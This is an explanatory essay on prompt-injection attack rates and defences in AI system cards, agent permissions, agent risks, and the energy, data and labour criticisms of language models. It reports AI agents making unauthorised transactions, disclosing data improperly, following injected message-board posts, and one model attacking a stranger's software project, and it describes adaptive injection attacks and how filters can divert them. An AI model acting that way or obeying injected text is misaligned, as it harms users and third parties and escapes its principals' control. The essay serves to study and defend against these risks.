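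Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results for 1,804 of these attacks in 37 scenarios. Attackers succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time with one attempt and 1.0 per cent with 15. For Claude Opus 5, the rates were 0.4 and 4.8 per cent. Among other companies' models, the success rate within 15 attempts was 9.2 per cent for the best and between 24 and 53 per cent for most. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported success rates of 8.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a set of almost the same size.

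The number of attempts matters a great deal. If each attempt works with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A defence that stops 99 per cent of attempts has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) therefore rejects the common view that such a defence is good enough. He argues that nothing people do with databases online would be safe if protection against SQL injection worked only 99 per cent of the time.

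Real attacks are not independent of one another. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same e-mail to a thousand inboxes. Many of the assistants reading it may run on the same model, so it will probably either fail on nearly all of them or work on many.

A fixed set of attacks can also make a model look safer than it is, because real attackers adapt. Anthropic therefore reports tests with Gray Swan's automated attacker, which improves its attacks by trial and error and gets 200 attempts at each scenario. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, with and without Anthropic's safeguards against prompt injection.

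| Test | Fable 5.1, no safeguards | Fable 5.1, safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 2.68% | 0.39% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Operating a screen | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Browsing, attacks developed on an older model | 2.64% | 0% | 2.09% | 0% |

The stronger attacker trained on the same 40 coding scenarios that Anthropic then used for the test, an advantage few real attackers would have. Still, its results are a reason to be cautious about a zero success rate for attacks. The Decoder had reported that Opus 5 might have solved prompt injection in browsers, because no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. In coding tasks with the safeguards off, more than 90 per cent of the stronger attacker's attempts against the same model succeeded.

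Fable 5.1's coding results also show how one safeguard can undermine another. Anthropic's filters pass requests that look like hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, the older model handled about 64 per cent of requests, and all the successful attacks were against that model. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The newer model may still be vulnerable, because the filters may have diverted the most effective attacks.

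### Do images add to the risk?

Outside instructions can also reach a model through images, since a screenshot can show it the same words as a text file. On Gray Swan's fixed set of attacks, most of Fable 5.1's failures came when it operated a computer through its screen. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1 per cent of the time in those tasks, 0.3 per cent in coding and never in other tasks with tools. VentureBeat reported an even larger difference for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. No attack on that model succeeded in a coding test, but 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded through a graphical interface. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded there 78.6 per cent of the time.

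The adaptive tests in the table suggest the opposite, since both models were much more vulnerable to attack when coding than when using a screen. All of these tests changed the tasks and the attacks along with the form of the input, so they can't isolate the effect of images. A matched comparison would show a model the same page once as text and once as a screenshot.

### Teaching the model whom to follow

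One remedy is to train models to rank instructions by their source. The model provider's rules come first, then those of the application's developer, then the user's, and text that arrives through a tool has no authority of its own. After OpenAI gave GPT-5 Mini extra training on conflicts between these sources, its score on a test of conflicts between developer and user rose from 0.83 to 0.95. Its score on conflicts between provider and developer stayed at 0.86. Scores in science and mathematics held steady, but the model's win rate against o1 in chat comparisons fell from 71 to 66 per cent.

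This matched comparison shows that a model can learn much of the ranking. Attacks through outside content seem harder to resist. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of attacks in which a user tried to override higher-ranking instructions, but on 3.77 per cent of those that came through e-mails, web pages and other material. The two tests used different tasks, so the rates are only roughly comparable.

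OpenAI also trains a second model to find attacks that work on its agents, then trains the agents to ignore them. In the company's own tests, attacks through outside content succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21 per cent against GPT-6 Astra. But those tests use the same automated attacker as the training, so the results may understate how often other attacks succeed. At 0.21 per cent per attempt, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3 per cent of the time, well below the 8.5 per cent that Gray Swan measured with attacks from outside the company.

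### Limiting what the agent may do

The other approach is to assume that the model will sometimes follow the wrong text and to restrict what can happen next. David C recommends doing this with ordinary software, using fixed rules that do not depend on a language model's output. He quotes a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have only a party's privileges while it processes text from that party. A caterer can't order sandwiches for the office, so an assistant couldn't do so while reading the caterer's e-mail, whatever the model wrote.

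Restricting an agent's access when it reads outside content has a drawback, because people want agents to act on what they read. An assistant that loses calendar access whenever it opens a stranger's e-mail can't add the meeting the stranger proposes. David C accepts this consequence and writes that language models may be the wrong tool where an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk.

OpenAI's browser agent is less restricted. OpenAI designed it to ask for confirmation before actions such as purchases and sending e-mail, and advises people to use it logged out of their accounts where they can. The protection a confirmation gives depends on what enforces it. If software holds back every payment until the user clicks, an injected instruction cannot skip that step. If the model decides when to ask, a model that mistakes an injected instruction for the user's may pay without asking.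 Users may also stop reading the requests if they see dozens a day.

Anthropic's safeguards fall between the two approaches. One program checks incoming text for signs of injection, and in the strictest mode a second blocks dangerous tool calls before they run. With both switched on, none of the 1,100 browsing attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded. This is encouraging, but even if the attempts were independent, the result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.3 per cent.

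### What the lists of 2021 left out

Most of the 21 risks that Weidinger and colleagues listed depend on a reader, who believes a false statement, is insulted or uses a dangerous answer. A sceptical reader could often prevent the harm. They deliberately left out some of the harms that models could cause by acting directly, because they thought models combined with robotics needed a separate assessment. Two years later, Alan Chan and colleagues made direct action central in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023). They judged how agentic a system is by four characteristics, including the directness of its impact, meaning how far it affects the world without a person in between.

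*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) uses hallucination to show how risk changes when a model can act. A hallucination that would be a wrong sentence in a chatbot can become a wrong payment or a corrupted database in an agent, and other services that rely on the database may then fail as well.

The early lists of risks barely covered actions that nobody can undo. Such actions also matter for the argument about accumulating errors. A reasoning model can fix a faulty step in a calculation by redoing it, but redoing a payment or a deletion does not reverse it, so these actions have to be checked beforehand.

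OpenAI measured such mistakes in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, confusingly similar files and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0 per cent of the relevant tests before it received written rules about when to ask the user, and in 7.4 per cent afterwards. For GPT-6 Astra, the rate fell only from 6.8 to 4.3 per cent, and its rate of improper data disclosure did not fall. OpenAI designed the tests to be difficult, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, but the drop for Sol suggests that many of its mistakes came from not asking the user first.

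Errors that spread while the systems are running were also missing. Bommasani and colleagues warned in 2021 that a defect in one base model could spread to every model adapted from it. Agents can also spread errors through long-term memory, where, as Wibowo and Polyzos describe, a false record from one session can influence many later ones. When software drops or condenses the early parts of a long task, an agent may also lose a safety rule or the record of a user's allergy.

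Agents can also take instructions from one another. OpenAI gave an agent a browsing task and access to a simulated message board with posts urging it to act improperly. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the posts in 52 per cent of runs, while GPT-6 Astra engaged with the board in 27 per cent and never followed them. If each affected agent passes an instruction to $m$ others, and each of those follows it and passes it on with probability $q$, then each affected agent will affect $mq$ more on average. The instruction tends to keep spreading if $mq$ is greater than one, so if $q$ were 0.52, two readers per agent would be enough. OpenAI did not test whether agents passed the posts on, and it had revised the board repeatedly to provoke bad behaviour, so the real value of $q$ could be far lower.

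## Which criticisms were about developers' practices, not the models?

Some of the objections raised in 2021 would apply even to a model that never stated a falsehood or followed a planted instruction. Bender and colleagues also criticised the energy companies use for language models, their failure to document the datasets they gather, and readers' readiness to assume that a person meant what fluent text says. These claims can still be wrong, but the evidence on them comes from electricity meters, company documents and payslips, and a higher benchmark score has little bearing on it.

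Bender's recent writing mostly criticises what people and companies do. The 2026 encyclopedia article has sections on AI as "a way to hide and devalue human labor" and "a way to shift accountability". In June 2026 Bender told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that the parrot paper had missed one major harm: exploitative data labour, together with the mass use of creative and intellectual work as training data. AInauten News' *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”* (2026) summarises the interview.

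### The training estimates of 2019

The energy figures in the parrot paper came from Emma Strubell's team (2019). They estimated that developing one translation model with neural architecture search, in which software tries many network designs, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. A single training run of a basic BERT model took about as much energy as a flight across the United States.

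The larger figure was far too high. In 2021 David Patterson's team at Google, which had the company's records, put the search's emissions at 3.2 tonnes, about one eighty-eighth of the estimate. Strubell's team had assumed that the search used less efficient hardware than it did, and full-size networks instead of small ones. Jeff Dean, who had complained that the draft of the parrot paper ignored work on efficiency, was one of Patterson's co-authors. The correction supports Dean's complaint, but also the critics' demand for disclosure, since outsiders had to guess at numbers Google already had.

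Bender and colleagues also warned that running a model could eventually use far more resources than training it. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) reports that this has happened, because so many people now use the models.

### How much energy an answer takes

Google reported in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh and the processors and memory around them used 0.06. Machines kept idle in reserve and the data centre's overhead, such as cooling, used about 0.02 each. A narrower method that counts only the active chips gives 0.10 Wh for the same prompts, so the choice of method alone can change the reported figure by more than a factor of two.

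Median energy use describes a typical prompt and is a poor guide to the total. If one prompt in a hundred started a task that used a thousand times as much energy, the median would hardly change, but the total would be about eleven times as large.

Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them so that each covered the servers and the data centre's overhead.

| Task | Typical energy | Range | Estimates behind the typical value |
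|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.16–0.99 | 7 |
| One image | 1.2 Wh | 0.63–13 | 3 |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 Wh | 1.1–34 | 10, nine of them from one modelling study |
| Short video clip | 124 Wh | 4.3–944 | 3 |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 Wh | 60–290 | 1 |
| A developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 Wh | 1,200–5,900 | 2 |

The figure for chat is fairly reliable, because five estimates for the standard chatbots agree within a factor of 1.8. The figures for reasoning are much less certain. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) uses an outside estimate of 33.8 Wh for a single GPT-5 prompt with 10,000 tokens of input, 1,500 of output and a high reasoning setting, which is at the top of Bahi's range. Two analysts estimated the agent figures from their own usage logs.

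An agent uses so much energy because it calls the model many times, and each call processes the growing record of the task again. One of the two analysts, Simon Couch, estimated 1,950 Wh per million tokens of output, 390 per million tokens of new input, and 39 per million tokens that the model has already processed and partly stored. At those rates, an agent that makes 40 calls with an average of 50,000 stored tokens each, reads 60,000 new tokens and writes 20,000 would use about 140 Wh: 78 for the stored text, 23 for the new text and 39 for the output. A final message of 300 tokens would account for about 0.6 Wh of the total.

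No company has published how much energy it takes to read stored text. Couch puts it at a tenth of the energy needed for new text. The example would use 70 Wh if the true share were 1 per cent and 257 Wh if it were 25 per cent, so this unknown explains most of the range in the table.

Agents also waste energy while hardware sits idle. Parolari (2026), in *La IA agéntica promete hacer tareas completas por nosotros*, reports a study from the South Korean university KAIST in which some agent queries used up to 136.5 times as much energy as a chatbot query, partly because chips stayed on while the agent waited for its tools to respond. Several agents working together can waste more energy because, according to *Networking-Aware Energy Efficiency in Agentic AI Inference* (2026), they may each analyse the same data or repeat reasoning they could have shared.

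### Cheaper answers and a larger total

Google also reported that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. Whether total energy use falls too depends on how people use the models.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot 20 short questions a day, which takes $20\times0.34=6.8$ Wh. A year later, every task needs only half as much energy, but the same person now also gives an agent one task a day:

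$$\frac{6.8+150}{2}\approx 78\ \text{Wh}$$

Each answer now uses less energy, but the person's daily use has risen more than elevenfold. Dividing the daily energy use of a billion such people by 24 hours gives their average power.

| Daily use | Energy per person | Average power for a billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 20 short answers | 6.8 Wh | 0.28 gigawatts |
| The same and one agent task, everything twice as efficient | 78 Wh | 3.3 gigawatts |
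| The same and one agent task, everything 33 times as efficient | 4.8 Wh | 0.20 gigawatts |

A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt. Efficiency would have to improve 23-fold to offset the one agent task. Google's gain would have been enough, but it applied to ordinary text prompts in one year, and nobody has published a similar gain for agents.

Data centres' total electricity use has grown so far. The International Energy Agency estimated that they used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, around 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. The research firm Gartner expects their use to rise from 447 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 565 in 2026, with servers built for AI using 31 per cent of the 2026 total. That share includes training and many kinds of AI besides chatbots.

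Chat alone is a small part of this. *The environmental impact of ICT* calculates that chatbot queries, at 0.3 Wh each, use 750 megawatt-hours a day, an average of about 31 megawatts. Bahi calculates that if a billion people each delegated ten tasks a day to agents, they would need 63 gigawatts, nearly as much as all the world's data centres in 2026. This is an illustration, not a forecast, since few people use agents that much. A user who says that one question uses almost no energy and a critic who objects to new power stations can therefore both have their figures right.

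*The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026) introduces a podcast in which Gebru, one of the paper's original authors, still raises the environmental objection. She argues that AI data centres do great environmental damage and aren't really necessary. Measurements can test the claim about damage, but whether the data centres are necessary depends on what people get from them and whether something else could have met the same need.

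### What developers publish about their data

Bender and colleagues also objected to what they called documentation debt, which builds up when a company gathers data without recording what is in it, until the collection is too large to document afterwards. They proposed that developers budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much data as they can document.

The leading developers have not followed this advice. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan et al., 2025) scored companies on how much they disclose about their models. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. This edition added new questions and companies, so the drop probably overstates how much any one company's practice got worse. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

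Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, though they have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market. Under the European Commission's template, developers name the main public datasets and list the top 10 per cent of scraped web domains by amount of content taken. Such a summary could show that a news site was a major source, but not whether the data contained a particular person's phone number or how a dataset describes women or Muslims, which is closer to what Bender and colleagues wanted to know.

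Secrecy about training data also makes the other criticisms harder to settle, as with the reversal curse in GPT-4. OLMo's developers published their data, so disclosure is possible, at least for a small model. Larger companies have reasons to avoid disclosure, including competition and lawsuits over copied books.

### The people who make the data

The critics of 2021 hardly discussed the working conditions of data labellers, though some remedies for the other criticisms depend on labelling. Before software can learn to detect abuse, people usually have to read and label examples of it. TIME reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya employed by the outsourcing company Sama took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. OpenAI used the labels to build a toxicity detector. In 2022 Sama also began collecting violent and sexual images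 for OpenAI, but ended the work early.

Image data has a longer history of cheap labour. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs from 2009, helped make modern image recognition possible. Fei-Fei Li's team had the photographs labelled through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where clients pay people small sums for small tasks. Bender cites a 2021 study by Denton and colleagues, who argue that the project treated its workers as interchangeable, on the assumption that everyone recognises images in the same way. This assumption also affects the data, because people may agree on whether a photograph shows a dog, but whether they think somebody looks wealthy or threatening depends much more on who they are.

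Some people receive nothing for the training data they contribute. Google has used CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that check whether a website's visitor is human, to produce training data for reading scanned text and for self-driving cars. Developers of image generators trained them on artists' work taken from the web.

Bender describes data work as badly paid and insecure, with frequent wage theft. The evidence consists largely of journalism, interviews and workers' own accounts. The Data Workers' Inquiry, for example, collects accounts from workers who research conditions in their own workplaces (Techtonic, *Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna, authors, "The AI Con"*, 2025). This evidence establishes that these conditions exist, but not how common they are. Bender also quotes a 2020 estimate that data work makes up 80 per cent of the effort in a machine-learning product. A typical product then needed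 its own labelled dataset, so the estimate may not hold for a model that learns mostly from scraped text.

As models have improved, developers have come to need specialists such as doctors, lawyers and physicists to write and judge difficult answers. Mercor, which supplies them, reached a valuation of $10 billion in late 2025. Constitutional AI and automatic checks on code also replace some human judgements. Developers can make both changes without paying better for the labelling that remains.

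### Reading a person into the text

Long before large language models, people assumed there was a mind behind a program's words. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist with a short list of rules. If a user typed "You hate me", it could reply "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum expected anyone who saw the rules to realise how little the program did. Instead, his secretary asked to be alone with it, and some psychologists hoped to use it to treat more patients.

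Bender still gives the explanation from "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", that readers are used to there being a person behind the words. The habit works even when readers have some facts about the writer wrong, and it continues when there is no writer. Companies can make readers more or less likely to assume a person is there. Bender points out that having chatbots take turns and call themselves "I" are both design decisions.

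In Salvaggio's reading of the parrot paper, a chatbot has no message of its own, but its output still conveys the intent of the company that built it. A reader who treats the chatbot as a well-meaning acquaintance may therefore overlook the company that chose its rules and earns money from the conversation.

In experiments reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. AI can persuade people without being mistaken for a person, since an argument can be sound whoever or whatever wrote it. But the result does confirm that text can change what people do without a human author at the moment of writing.

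Persuasion that users do not notice seems to be much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation. This counts against the fear that a slanted assistant will quietly change its users' politics, though the difference may partly reflect how much the chatbot argued, since the policy came up only occasionally in the covert condition but filled the open conversation. Even a 1-point shift could decide a close referendum if a company with hundreds of millions of users tried it. Trying it would be the company's decision, though the size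 of the effect would depend on the model and its users.

### Who is accountable for many agents?

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed four things that make it hard to hold anyone responsible for a computer's decision: many people have a hand in the system, its makers disclaim liability in the licence, everyone accepts bugs as normal, and the computer is easy to blame. Suppose a city council uses software to assess benefit claims, and the software wrongly rejects a pensioner's claim. The council bought it from a contractor, who built it on a model from an AI company, which tells customers in its terms to check the output. Each of the three can blame another. A more accurate model would lead to fewer such cases but would still leave it unclear who should answer for the rest.

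Salvaggio (2026), in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, argues that systems of many agents make this worse. Agents write code that other agents run and check, so an error can pass through several steps before anybody notices. In one example, a budgeting program works for the single man who generated it, but a fixed number in its code leads to overdraft fees for a single mother. Salvaggio calls such programs "slopware", software that people generate faster than anyone can review it. The other costs also grow, because changing one line of code can set off a group of agents.

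A system can decline to answer, so Salvaggio's claim that hallucinations are mathematically impossible to eliminate is too strong. Errors also don't always build up. Salvaggio accepts that having agents check one another's work has made these systems more reliable, and software tests catch some mistakes that no reader would. The claim about accountability is stronger, because a second agent that finds a bug still can't compensate the pensioner. Records help with accountability. After Claude Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic could reconstruct what it had done, and both published accounts. A small town with an AI-generated scheduling program may have no such logs and nobody able to read them.

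In *The left is missing out on AI* (2025), which Cybernetic Forests quotes, the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans argues that many left-wing intellectuals treat questions about AI's abilities as settled because they think of it as a program stringing together likely words. He thinks calling AI autocomplete may have been defensible in 2023, when chatbots were "more toy than tool", but no longer is. Salvaggio replies that serious critics never relied on the technology being useless, since AI has to work to threaten anyone's job and has to be used before it needs new power stations.

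The reply is right about labour and accountability, but in their 2021 paper Bender and colleagues also argued that research on large language models might be leading the field "down the garden path", using up effort that other approaches could have used better. That argument does depend on what the models can do, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 count against it, though they don't show whether another approach would have achieved more.

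Usefulness also matters to the objection about energy, because Bender and colleagues wanted people to weigh the risks of language technology against its benefits. They asked whether it was fair for residents of the Maldives, which rising seas may flood by 2100, to suffer the environmental harm from ever larger English models when nobody was building similar models for Dhivehi, their language. A model that worked well in Dhivehi would partly answer that objection by giving the islanders a share of the benefits, but they would still bear more of the climate damage than the people who use the models most.
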